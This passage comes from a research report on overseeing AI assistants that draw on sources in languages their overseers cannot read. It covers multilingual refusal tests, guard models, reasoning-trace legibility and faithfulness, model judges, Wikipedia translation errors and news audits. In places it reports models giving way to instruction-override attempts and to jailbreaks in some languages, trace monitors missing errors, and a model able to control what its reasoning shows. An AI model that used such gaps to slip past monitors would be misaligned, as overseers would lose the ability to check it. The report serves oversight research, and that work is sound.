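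*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a test by government AI safety institutes, found a smaller gap. The institutes gave two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, requests in ten languages, and human annotators judged whether each response was safe and relevant. The average share of acceptable responses was 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other, and every language came within about 10–15% of the English result. Japanese and Mandarin Chinese lagged behind English, as did Kiswahili, so the problem wasn't confined to languages with little data.

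Protection also varied with the kind of request and was weakest against attempts to override a model's instructions. For these, at least one model gave acceptable responses only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in the best of the other languages, by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other. Most of these results come from a single run with few annotators per language.

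Some responses are neither refusals nor harmful. When one model was asked in Telugu whether a man was someone's parent, it wrote text that the annotators could barely translate, then switched to English and described the life of the actress Reese Witherspoon. The institutes added a "not applicable" label for responses that fitted neither category.

Laboratories test newer models mostly in languages where refusals are likely to be reliable. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) describes a test with several thousand requests in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported minimal differences across seven languages (Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian). None of these is low-resource by the usual measures, so the result is little help in predicting what the model would do in Yoruba. Anthropic's *System Card*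 (2026) for the later Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 acknowledges that output quality varies by language and reports that Mythos 5.1 handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than other recent Claude models.

### Recognizing harm without refusing

A model that answers a harmful request in Khmer may have failed to detect the harm, or may have detected it and answered anyway. The answer looks the same in both cases, so *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) examines what happens inside three open-weight models to tell them apart.

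They first measured refusals in 23 languages, with 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each. They counted a language as high-resource if it made up more than 1% of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, and low-resource if it made up less than 0.1%. The six low-resource languages were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, high-resource languages | Harmful requests refused, low-resource languages |
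|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 70.3% |
| Average | 87.9% | 43.9% |

In the seven languages between these groups, which include Arabic, the average was 78.9%. Gemma's rate fell 24 points from the high-resource group to the low-resource group and Qwen's fell 57, so a shortage of text in a language doesn't by itself determine how well a model will refuse in it. The models refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages.

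The team then looked for signs that the models had recognized the harm:

1. They recorded each model's internal activity as it read harmful and harmless requests in the ten high-resource languages.
2. They averaged the activity for each group. The difference between the two averages is a pattern that they call the harmfulness direction.
3. They scored requests in other languages by how strongly this pattern appeared in the model's activity.

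In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request still had more than an 85% chance of scoring above a randomly chosen harmless one. However, harmful requests tended to score lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model usually refuses requests that score above 5. In English, harmful requests score around 8 and harmless ones around 1. In Yoruba, harmful requests score around 4 and harmless ones around 0. The model's activity still distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in Yoruba, but both score below the level at which it usually refuses.

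Strengthening the pattern restored many refusals, and the low-resource languages needed a larger boost. Some requests still got an answer, and in some languages the separation was weak from the start. The explanation therefore fits many of the failures but not all of them, and the paper's title slightly overstates the result.

Aziz and colleagues also tested a repair that needs little data. They trained a small classifier on the high-resource languages and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. The classifier strengthens the pattern when a request seems harmful and weakens it otherwise. With the classifier, the refusal rate was 54.5 points higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones, compared with about 34 points for the unmodified models. The method still requires someone to supply 64 reliable examples in each target language, such as Khmer.

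The result resembles the earlier finding that models can keep information about the limits of their knowledge while becoming worse at expressing it. This experiment didn't test whether a model that writes an unsupported sentence about Egyptian wheat prices also has some internal sign that the price is missing. That would be useful to know, but a pattern for harmfulness would not reveal it.

### Guard models

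A developer needs to know how often a guard model misses harmful text and how often it flags harmless text. A guard that never flags anything raises no false alarms. For this reason, *BabelSafe* (2026), which compares a new guard with 11 others, highlights low false-alarm rates only for guards that catch at least half of the harmful examples.

Guards trained for a language other than English can work almost as well as English ones. *IndicGuard* (2026) gives results for guards trained separately in English and ten Indic languages, partly on examples adapted to local culture. The English guard classified 86.4% of users' requests correctly, and the others ranged from 83.6% for Tamil to 85.1% for Marathi. On models' responses, the English guard scored 84.9% and the others between 81.2% and 84.1%.

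*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) warns that a guard can do well in English and much worse in other languages because it was never trained to separate harmful from harmless text in them. A small version of HaloGuard averaged 86.1 on both an outside test in 17 languages and the developers' own multilingual test, which they found reassuring. But an average over 17 languages can hide a failure in one of them. The developers also publish missed harm and false alarms separately for each language, which is more useful to someone who relies on the guard in only one language.

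Some detectors also do well in languages they were not trained on. In *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a detector in 11 languages to recognize attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Its F1 score was 98.5%, and it averaged 97.1% in new languages. They built the training data by having a language model translate English prompts, then checked the meaning by translating the results back into English, so some faulty translations may have passed.

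Another approach is to translate the text into English and run an English classifier on it. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which this worked better than multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages. They also cite work showing that translation can change the meaning of a harmful text enough for a safety system to miss it. A classifier given only the translation then has the same problem as the wheat analyst.

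Guards aren't built to solve most of her problem. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), researchers gave a guard called ShieldGemma-27B prompts that asked for misinformation. It labelled 6% of them unsafe in English, 4% in Arabic, 2% in Nepali and none in Igbo. The low rate in English matters more than the decline, because a guard that misses 94% of such prompts offers little protection from misinformation. Another guard, Llama Guard 3, did better. But the analyst's request is innocent, and so is the sentence saying that Russia will extend its export quota, so even a guard that worked perfectly in every language could let that sentence through.

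### Harmful requests and ordinary questions

Tests of refusals show that safety training carries over unevenly from one language to another, not that ordinary answers with foreign sources are false. The tests also change the language of the request, whereas the analyst writes in English and only her sources are in other languages. A model could answer dangerous questions in Yoruba and still summarise a Yoruba news story correctly, or refuse every dangerous question and misread the story. Jailbreak rates therefore can't replace direct tests of how models read foreign sources, or of factual inconsistency between languages.

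The two kinds of failure probably share some causes. Most of the studies that Lemofouet and colleagues reviewed attribute the safety failures to uneven training data, which also affects how well a model reads. One study found that models became both less safe and worse at following instructions in languages with fewer resources.

Sometimes a single answer is both unsafe and false. The review describes a test in Hausa in which GPT-OSS-20B recommended toxic local products as safe for people. An overseer who didn't read Hausa would have no reason to stop that answer.

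A web page can also contain text meant to steer the assistant that reads it, and the analyst would not notice such text in Arabic. Vij and colleagues found weak results for attempts to override instructions, which is a reason for concern, although their test put the text in the user's prompt and not in a page the model had fetched. Newer models may resist better. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an outside benchmark of instructions hidden in material that a model reads.

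### The language of the reasoning

A reasoning trace might show the analyst how the assistant got from the Russian story to its English sentence. She could probably read it, because models tend to reason in English. But many people ask in other languages, and Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025) point out in *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* that these users find it harder to check the steps or locate a mistake when the explanation isn't in their language.

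Telling a model which language to reason in often doesn't work. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave open-weight models multiple-choice questions in 15 languages and told them to think in the language of the question. The largest model, a Llama with 70 billion parameters trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, wrote only 5% of its reasoning in the requested language for German and 9% for Yoruba. When the researchers wrote the first words of the reasoning in that language, these shares rose to 81% and 94%.

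The switch can make answers worse. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters got 26% of the Yoruba questions right when it mostly ignored the instruction, and 8% when it reasoned in Yoruba. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so a score of 8% suggests the model may often have failed to produce a usable answer. The largest model fell only from 40% to 36% in Yoruba, and its average over the 14 languages other than English rose from about 67% to 70%.

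Barua and colleagues found a much larger drop in accuracy on difficult mathematics. When a 32-billion-parameter model reasoned in the language of the question instead of English, its accuracy fell by an average of 28.8% across nine languages. In another experiment, they trained several models on the same 20,000 English reasoning traces. The table shows the results for Qwen3 8B on 500 mathematics problems.

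| Language of the problem | Correct, reasoning in English | Correct, reasoning in that language |
|---|---|---|
| French | 94.4% | 89.2% |
| Chinese | 96.0% | 70.6% |
| Latvian | 93.6% | 70.0% |
| Telugu | 90.2% | 30.0% |
| Swahili | 71.4% | 21.2% |
| Average of nine languages | 90.4% | 62.0% |

The model evidently understood most of the Telugu problems, since it could solve 90% of them when reasoning in English, but it couldn't keep up a long argument in Telugu. Training only on English traces must have widened the gap. Barua and colleagues also found that the accuracy lost by reasoning in the user's language depends on the length of the reasoning, and that in some cases models did better in that language. Working out whether a news story says that a quota will end takes far fewer steps than a competition problem, so a readable trace might reduce accuracy only slightly on such questions.

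Zhao and colleagues compared the quality of traces directly by swapping them between languages. They gave a model a school mathematics question in one language, along with the trace it had written for the same question in another, and asked for the answer. The model got 40% of the Chinese questions right with traces from the Telugu versions, and 87% of the Telugu questions right with traces from the Chinese versions. Traces were more interchangeable between related languages, such as English and German, than between distant ones.

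Part of the difference comes from how well the model uses a trace after writing it. The model usually did better with its Swahili and Telugu traces when the team translated them into English, although the reasoning was the same. An overseer who reads such a trace in translation may therefore follow it more easily than the model could follow the original.

Some developers reward a model when its reasoning traces in other languages resemble English ones. *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2026) measured 16 features of traces in ten languages, including their similarity to English traces and how often the model checked its own work. Similarity to English tended to accompany correct answers, but the strength of the link between a feature and accuracy varied a lot from language to language, and for some features the link reversed. The study covers only mathematics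 and models of up to 8 billion parameters, but it is a reason not to assume that a monitor built for English traces can recognize good reasoning in Thai.

### Readable and faithful traces

A reasoning trace is readable if a person can follow it and faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, and it can have either property without the other.

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), a team at Google DeepMind uses a language model to score the legibility of reasoning traces from 0 to 4. A trace gets 4 if it is easy to follow and entirely in the language of the question, and 0 if it is gibberish or in a different language. A separate score, coverage, measures whether the trace contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer.

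One of their examples is an English question about the longest side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. A model reasons correctly in German, explains Pythagoras' theorem and answers 5. The trace gets 4 for coverage and 0 for legibility.

The rule is strict because Emmons and colleagues assume that the first reader of a trace will be the person who asked the question, and that she has no translation tool. They also think a monitor should flag any unexpected change of language. But they acknowledge that the rule may not suit tasks that benefit from reasoning in another language, such as translation, or models that reason mostly in one language whatever language the user writes in.

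The most useful trace for the wheat report would quote the Russian sentence about the quota, so that a colleague could see the "not" immediately. But under the rule, a trace that mixes languages scores about 2. A model trained to raise its score might therefore stop quoting its sources in the original language. Emmons and colleagues advise against using the scores in training, because a measure used as a target tends to stop measuring what it was meant to.

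The five models tested scored between 97% and 100% for legibility, including DeepSeek-R1, which occasionally switched to Chinese. But the tests used standard benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions are mostly in English. The large Llama model that wrote 5% of its reasoning in German would score 0 or 1 on most of the German questions, even if every step were correct and in perfect English.

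Legibility is also no evidence of faithfulness, as Emmons and colleagues acknowledge. To test faithfulness, Zhao and colleagues changed a number in the last sentence of a trace and checked whether the model's answer changed with it. If a model ignores the change, its answer probably didn't depend on that sentence. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model copied the wrong number in 12% of English cases, 43% of German cases and 60% of Swahili cases. Its English traces were therefore the least reliable guide to how it reached its answers, although an English-speaking overseer would find them the easiest to read.

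Zhao and colleagues conclude that models generally depend more on their reasoning traces outside English, but their figures show this clearly for only two of the eight models. One of the smaller models copied the wrong number more often in English than in German, French or Swahili. The test also counts copying an obvious error as faithfulness, although such copying isn't desirable.

A readable and faithful trace can still be wrong. Suppose the analyst's assistant misreads a Russian story and writes, in clear English, "The Russian story says the quota will be extended, so I will report that." The trace may describe exactly how the assistant reached its answer, but the analyst can't find the misreading without someone who reads Russian.

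A monitor with access to a reasoning trace may not be able to use it, even without a language barrier. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade analyses of security flaws in computer code as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the reasoning trace, the answer and a reference answer. For one of the models under test, the jury chose the right grade 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have scored 53%. Across all three models under test, it marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

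Li and colleagues also warn that companies may show users a summary in place of the original trace, and that a summary can leave out hesitation and changes of mind. For the analyst, the most useful line in a trace might be one that expresses uncertainty about whether a Chinese figure is in thousands or tens of thousands, and a summary could easily drop it. Traces may also become less dependable as models improve. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be among its most capable models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

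### Judges that cannot read the answers

The people who test these safeguards have the analyst's problem on a larger scale, because they can't read most of the answers they have to grade. They usually have another model do the grading. xAI used a separate model to decide whether Grok 4.20 had refused each request. Aziz and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, then had people check 600 of its decisions, and the checkers agreed with 92.5% of them. The model was more likely to mark an answer as a refusal when it wasn't one than to miss a real refusal, so the true refusal rate in low-resource languages may be lower than 43.9%.

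The safety institutes had annotators for every language, so they could measure how often their model judge disagreed with people.

| Language | Judgments on which the model and the annotators differed |
|---|---|
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili and Malay | 5% or less each |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

Disagreement didn't follow the amount of digital text available in a language. Japanese has far more than Kiswahili but had the most disagreement. Different people annotated each language, and some may have been stricter than others, so the judge may not account for all of the disagreement.

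The judge and the annotators disagreed most often about responses that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content. In one case, someone asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what the test would need. The judge accepted the response because it contained a warning, while the annotator rejected it because the details seemed to encourage the test. Local norms of politeness may add to the disagreement. Vij and colleagues report that responses in Japanese, Korean, French and Farsi tended to avoid a direct refusal, which would seem impolite, and all four are among the six languages with the most disagreement.

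These errors are large enough to affect comparisons between languages. If a laboratory used this judge and found its model five points less safe in Japanese than in English, the difference could come from the model or from the judge. Someone who reads Japanese would have to check a sample of the responses to find out which.

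## Audits and incidents in deployed systems

The Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a Swiss non-profit, pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with language models. Its translators should be able to read both languages, and so catch errors that the wheat analyst can't. In January 2026, volunteer editors on the English Wikipedia presented evidence that some OKA translators had published invented text and cited pages that did not support it. A transcript from the search company Kagi (2026) reproduces the editors' argument, which lasted weeks on a Wikipedia noticeboard.

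*Ten thousand translated articles* (2026), a post on Wikimedia's Diff blog by OKA's founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, reports that 80 translators produced 10,000 articles over three years. Under OKA's *Instructions for editors*, a translator pastes the original article into Claude or ChatGPT, proofreads the draft, checks each reference and looks for anything the model has made up. If part of the original has no sources, the translator can leave it out, or translate it and find sources for it.

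According to 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles*, OKA advertised $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week and expected 5 to 20 articles a week, depending on their size. One editor calculated the pay at $2.29 an hour. Zimmermann replied that $397 was the trial rate, that regular translators got up to $452 and mentors up to $634, and that OKA paid by the hour and set no quota. Still, the advertised pace would leave only two to eight hours per article in a 40-hour week. When OKA evaluated its own work in late 2025, it recorded 1,068 hours for 119 articles, or about nine hours each.

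### Opening the sources

One draft cited page 147 of a book for the claim that the La Bourdonnaye family came from a lordship in Brittany. Ilyas Lebleu, a volunteer editor whose first language is French, looked up the page and found that it covered families from Cadelac to Cado. The La Bourdonnaye family was on page 114, which did not mention the lordship either. In another article, the section on river transport was empty in the French original but contained a block of text in the English version.

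To avoid picking out only bad cases, Lebleu checked the first five articles in Wikipedia's list of OKA translations from French.

| Article | What Lebleu found |
|---|---|
| 20,000 Colombian peso note | Very accurate |
| 1824 Saint-Louis coal mine disaster | Good, with a few changed words |
| 16 May 1877 crisis | Very good, but a citation to one book had become a citation to another |
| 1914 French mobilization | Added sentences without sources, one of which the article later contradicts |
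| 1879 French Senate election | Half of the article was not in the French original, and a citation for the voting system led to pages about men who had died long before |

Someone who read only English might have noticed the contradiction in the mobilization article and a half-translated phrase, "state de siège", but little else. A reader had to compare the Senate article with the French one to find the extra half, and open the book to find the false citation. Even Lebleu couldn't check everything, because both books in the swapped citation were offline, and so, apparently, was one of the two main sources for the Senate article.

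Volunteers already reviewed OKA's new articles in a queue for drafts. One reviewer recalled a draft with serious source problems that several colleagues had missed, and said that reviewers do not normally check the text against its sources in detail. OKA's drafts were long and mostly fine, and the queue also contained much worse drafts.

### Checking a Polish article without Polish

Another volunteer, who didn't know Polish, ran the Polish original of an OKA article about a street called Walecznych through Google Translate and compared the result with OKA's English version. The analyst might do the same with her Russian story. The comparison raised four doubts, which Polish speakers, including the OKA translator, then reviewed.

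| Doubt | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The staircase was "glass", not "glazed" | Probably a false alarm |
| A couple had designed a building, not built it | Real error |
| Only the tiling resembled a nearby villa, not the whole house | Misleading wording, which the translator offered to change |
| Nothing in the Polish said that some windows were "rounded" | Real error |

The method did well here, since three of the four doubts led to a correction. The "built" error is like an error about an export quota, because one wrong verb made a fluent, plausible English sentence false. But the volunteer also matched the windows to the wrong house number. The staircase took longest to settle because a Polish speaker first called "glazed" an error, then changed his mind after somebody looked at the building on Google Street View. The comparison covered a single article and did not test whether the Polish article's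 own sources supported it.

### Four warnings

The editors did not ban OKA. Under their new rule, a translator who gets four justified warnings within six months for text unsupported by its sources loses the right to edit if anyone finds another case. Other editors may then delete that translator's work unless someone in good standing takes responsibility for it. The editor who proposed the rule chose four because Wikipedia's standard warnings have four levels.

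Zimmermann and the critics disagreed about whom to blame. Zimmermann agreed that two translators had caused many of the problems, and told them to review all their earlier articles before starting new ones. He told 404 Media that in some of the problem cases, translators had produced an unusual amount of work for their hours. Critics replied that OKA had told its translators to use language models and should have had someone review their work before publication. OKA's senior translators did review beginners' work closely, but less closely as the beginners gained experience.

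In his April post, Zimmermann describes the most serious case as a bad editorial decision, because the translator had added material not in the original. He concedes that the AI draft made the bad decision easier to miss. His distinction between translating and editing is reasonable, but OKA's instructions allowed translators to find new sources for unsourced passages, so some editing was part of the job. Lebleu also found that errors were most likely where the original had unsourced paragraphs or empty sections.

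Zimmermann has since tightened the instructions. Translators must now check that the cited sources support a sentence before they translate it. In January he had objected to a similar requirement for books that aren't online, which he expected to make translation "effectively impossible". OKA also began using a second model to compare each draft with the original. Zimmermann told 404 Media that early results showed the method was highly effective, but in April he wrote that OKA was still testing it and that it isn't reliable by itself. Comparing a draft with the French original might flag the extra half of the Senate article, but it doesn't check what is on page 147 of a cited book.

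### Flagged articles and faulty articles

Zimmermann's main defence is that editors flagged well under 1% of the 10,000 articles for problems of this kind. That figure depends on how many articles anybody checked. If only 1% of the articles had a serious fault, a check of five would find one about 5% of the time. Lebleu found one in the first five, so either that was bad luck or the true rate is higher than 1%. Five articles are too few to show how much higher, since one faulty article in five is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 70%. If two careless translators wrote most of the bad articles, the rate would also vary a lot between translators.

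The evaluation from late 2025 covered more articles and ten language pairs. According to *Ten thousand translated articles*, translators changed 27% of the models' text before publication. About three-quarters of the corrections fixed problems the model had introduced, and the rest addressed weaknesses in the original article. Between 5% and 6% of the errors changed the meaning. These figures are good evidence that nobody should publish the drafts unread, as Zimmermann also concludes. However, they count only what the translators corrected, so they would not include an invented section that a translator left alone.

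In March 2026, the English Wikipedia voted 40 to 2 to ban editors from using language models to write or rewrite articles. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that translation is one of two exceptions, provided that someone who knows both languages well enough to spot problems reviews the result. OKA already expected its translators to meet this condition. An organisation that assigns a bilingual reviewer to the analyst's report would still need a way to check whether the reviewer had opened the Russian story.

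### False news in seven languages

While the Wikipedia editors followed up individual citations, other organisations have put the same questions to commercial chatbots in several languages and counted the bad answers. One of them, NewsGuard, tracks false claims in the news and sells data to AI developers. Its *January 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots Multilingual Edition* (2025) covers ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. The auditors asked about significant falsehoods in the news at the time and counted an answer as a failure if it contained a false claim or was a non-response.

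The results appear in the report by Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), *AI Misinformation Monitor*.

| Language | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Russian | 55% |
| Chinese | 51.33% |
| Spanish | 48% |
| German | 43.33% |
| English | 43% |
| Italian | 38.67% |
| French | 34.33% |

Each of these percentages corresponds to a whole number of answers out of 300, which would fit ten chatbots with 30 prompts each. If so, German and English differ by one answer. French and Russian differ by 62, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But a chatbot that declined to answer in Russian would count the same as one that repeated propaganda.

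Sadeghi and colleagues attribute the high failure rates in Russian and Chinese to weak sources and state-controlled outlets in those languages, which is plausible. The amount of training data would not explain the pattern well by itself, because the chatbots failed more often in English than in French or Italian, even though English has far more training data.

NewsGuard's rates don't describe ordinary use, because it asks only about falsehoods. In the BBC News study, chatbots answered most questions about ordinary stories correctly. NewsGuard's audit also doesn't test whether people can check answers that cite sources in a language they can't read, since a Russian who asks in Russian can usually open the cited page and read it.

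The analyst could still encounter the same outlets. If her assistant searches in Russian, it may find a false story on a state-controlled site, translate it accurately and cite it correctly. A bilingual reviewer who checked only whether the source supported the sentence would approve it. A Russian reader might recognise the outlet and distrust it, but the analyst may never have heard of it.

### The same questions in English and Mandarin

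A later NewsGuard audit covered only English and Mandarin. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports how 11 chatbots responded to ten false claims from NewsGuard's own database, all spread by Chinese state media or pro-China accounts. The auditors asked a neutral question about each claim and a leading question that assumed it was true. They also wrote a third prompt in the role of someone trying to spread the claim, but left it out of the main figures. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 24% of their English answers and 33% of their Mandarin ones.

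With 220 answers in each language, that is a difference of about 20 answers. Results for individual chatbots rest on very few answers. Meta AI had the largest relative gap, from 10% in English to 25% in Mandarin, or from two answers out of 20 to five. Three chatbots, including ChatGPT, did worse in English. The listed systems also include ChatGPT-5.5 alongside Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0, which were long out of date by July 2026.

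Five of the claims were about Taiwan and five about the West, and the subject made at least as much difference as the language.

| Subject of the claim | False answers in English | False answers in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| The West | 15% | 25% |
| Taiwan | 33% | 38% |

(The Mandarin figures average 31.5%, slightly below the 33% NewsGuard gives for Mandarin overall.) The chatbots gave more false answers to English questions about Taiwan than to Mandarin questions about the West. Lin and Blachez suggest that international media rarely cover Taiwan's local news, so Chinese state media supply much of what the chatbots find. Five claims per subject is a small sample, and the ones about Taiwan may have been harder to debunk. But if Lin and Blachez are right, asking in English gives the analyst limited protection when most of the reporting on her subject comes from state-controlled outlets.

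One false claim was that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. Mistral's assistant found no credible evidence for it when asked neutrally in English, but when asked the same question in Mandarin, it confirmed the claim and cited Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. DeepSeek cited a Chinese-language page of the Russian outlet Sputnik. Microsoft's Copilot cited AmigoNews.net, an English-language site that a French government agency has linked to employees of Chinese state media.

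The Copilot answer shows why it is risky for an overseer to trust only the sources she can read, though she might find that shortcut attractive. She could open the AmigoNews page, find the claim there in English and conclude that she had verified it. Perplexity told Lin and Blachez that users should check its answers against the cited sources. That check would catch a sentence that the source doesn't support, but it wouldn't catch a false source.

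### Broadcasters as judges

In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC tested AI assistants on ordinary news questions rather than chosen falsehoods. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) reports that 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each broadcaster used the same 30 core questions, such as "Is Türkiye in the EU?" The broadcasters found a significant issue, one that could materially mislead the user, in 45% of the answers.

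According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, professional journalists judged the assistants' answers and found that they misrepresented the news in every language and country tested. The broadcasters have a stake in the findings, since the assistants use their reporting, and DW's announcement includes a call for creators to get a fair share of the returns from AI. But the examples they published are specific enough for readers to judge for themselves.

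The toolkit lists 14 kinds of sourcing failure, including missing sources, invented links, out-of-date pages and sources that don't contain the claim. An overseer who can't read the source's language can still notice a dead link, such as ChatGPT's link to a nonexistent Wikipedia article on the EU's "enlargement goals for 2040".

Other failures can be caught only by reading the source. A Georgian broadcaster asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Perplexity found nothing about it on the site of Georgia's First Channel and answered that, according to the channel, he had not. An overseer who couldn't read Georgian would see a definite statement with a named source, although it rested only on a lack of coverage. In Finland, ChatGPT told the Swedish-language broadcaster that Francis was still pope, although the page it cited reported his death and named his successor. In Spain,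 ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", where the source had suggested a lack of "preparation". A reviewer using machine translation might well miss this last error, because the two words are close enough in meaning for the software to swap them.

The 45% covers every kind of problem, from wrong facts to missing context, and the journalists judged answers in languages they knew, so it is not an error rate for answers with foreign sources. Some of the answers did rely on sources in another language, however. LRT, Lithuania's public broadcaster, asked how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs. Gemini answered that the tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered certain goods, "including fentanyl-related items", and cited the White House. The White House page described the tariffs as punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking. If LRT put the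 question in Lithuanian, as the design suggests, its evaluator caught the mistake by reading a page in English. Few Americans could check an answer against a Lithuanian page the way many Lithuanians could check this one.

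## Proposals for making foreign-language evidence checkable

Someone who can't read Lithuanian could still check much of an answer based on a Lithuanian page if the assistant showed them the sentence it relied on, with a translation by a different system. Developers could include this evidence in every answer. They could also have a second model check each citation, or compare answers drawn from sources in different languages. Employers could pay bilingual reviewers to read some of the citations, and lawmakers could require a competent person to do so.

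### A record for every claim

An evidence record contains the exact passage in the original language, its location, an independent translation and notes on anything ambiguous. For the Chinese figure in the wheat report, it might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim in the report | Chinese importers have bought 300,000 tonnes since March. |
| Original passage | 3月以来,中国进口商已购买300万吨小麦。 |
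| Location | Cited story, third paragraph, with a saved copy of the page |
| Independent translation | Since March, Chinese importers have bought 3 million tonnes of wheat. |
| Note | 万 means "ten thousand", so 300万 is 3 million. |

The analyst can find this error without knowing Chinese, because the two English sentences disagree. The same check would work on the Russian record. The passage might be "Россия не будет продлевать квоту на экспорт пшеницы", and a competent translator would render *не* as "not". For the Egyptian price, the assistant would have no passage to quote, and the missing quotation would be a warning. If the assistant invented a quotation, a text search would not find it on the page. A program can run that search on every citation in any language.

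A different system has to translate the Chinese passage, without seeing the report. Otherwise the translation might repeat a mistake in the report and seem to confirm it.

Scholars have long made foreign-language evidence partly checkable by quoting the original alongside a translation. Purdue OWL's *Quoting and Translating*, a university writing guide, gives a line by the Polish poet Wisława Szymborska in Polish, followed by an English translation and the page number. A reader who knows Polish can check the translation, and a reader who doesn't can ask someone who does about that exact line.

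Software can supply the location too. MIT News' *Making it easier to verify an AI model's responses* describes SymGen, a system whose citations point to an exact place in the source, such as one cell of a database. Its developers wanted to spare fact-checkers from reading long documents. The analyst can't read the documents, so such citations would mainly help her Russian-speaking colleague, who could go straight to the cited sentence.

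The RAGTIME evaluation gives a reason to keep a record for each claim instead of each sentence. Lawrie and colleagues explain that when a citation supported only part of a sentence, nobody knew which part lacked support, so the whole sentence counted as unsupported. Suppose the wheat report had said that Egypt's state buyer "has opened a tender and is paying more than the world price". Separate records would show a passage supporting the claim about the tender and none supporting the claim about the price.

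The obvious drawback is how much the analyst would have to read. In RAGTIME's trial run, language models turned the passages that assessors had highlighted into an average of 146 questions per request. People chose the questions for the main evaluation and kept the number to 16. An assistant could store every record but show the analyst only those that her conclusions depend on, along with any in which the claim and the independent translation seem to conflict. Another model would probably have to identify those conflicts.

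A passage that is accurate but misleading is harder to deal with. A Russian story might quote an official promising to extend the quota, then report two paragraphs later that the government has overruled him. The assistant could quote the official exactly, the translation could be perfect, and the claim would still be false. Including the surrounding paragraphs would help, but if the analyst needs a translation of the whole story for each claim, the record saves her very little time.

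The evidence covers only parts of these records. Dietz and Yang's system got better automatic support scores when it copied passages than when it rewrote them, and intelligence analysts judged relevance better with a second translation. The question-answer table may be the closest thing to a full record that researchers have tested on people. People made better decisions with it but still let through almost a third of the bad translations.

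### A second model as a check

A second model can check whether the Russian passage supports the English sentence. This check could catch the lost "not", the wrong tonnage and the missing price, and it is cheap enough to run on every citation.

An even cheaper method doesn't ask the second model for a judgment. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so it can read a finished answer and measure how unlikely each token was. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, give the example of a Llama model that dated the United States' entry into the Second World War to 1942. A Qwen model, reading that answer, gave "1942" a low probability. Their measure is called perplexity:

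perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the second model assigns to each token of the answer. If an answer has two tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If the second token's probability is instead 0.02, the perplexity is 10, and the answer is more likely to be wrong.

Gorbett and Jana tested small models on standard English benchmarks. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the method ranked a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one 73% of the time, averaged over pairs of models. Using the first model's own uncertainty gave 59%, and chance would give 50%. The gain was largest where a model made confident mistakes. When OLMo 7B answered, its own uncertainty was no better than chance, but adding a Qwen model of the same size raised the figure to 90%. On these questions, the size of the ability gap between the two models made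 no clear difference.

The results were weaker when the models answered from a supplied text, which is closer to the analyst's case. Gorbett and Jana give detailed results for four pairs of models, and perplexity beat the first model's own uncertainty in only one of them. A related measure, based on the second model's uncertainty at each token, did better.

Perplexity is also an average, so one bad word may barely change it in a long sentence. A sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a perplexity of 2. Changing one of those probabilities to 0.02 raises it only to 2.3. A correct sentence with an unusual Egyptian name could easily score worse than one missing a "not", so the analyst would want to see the least likely words as well as the average.

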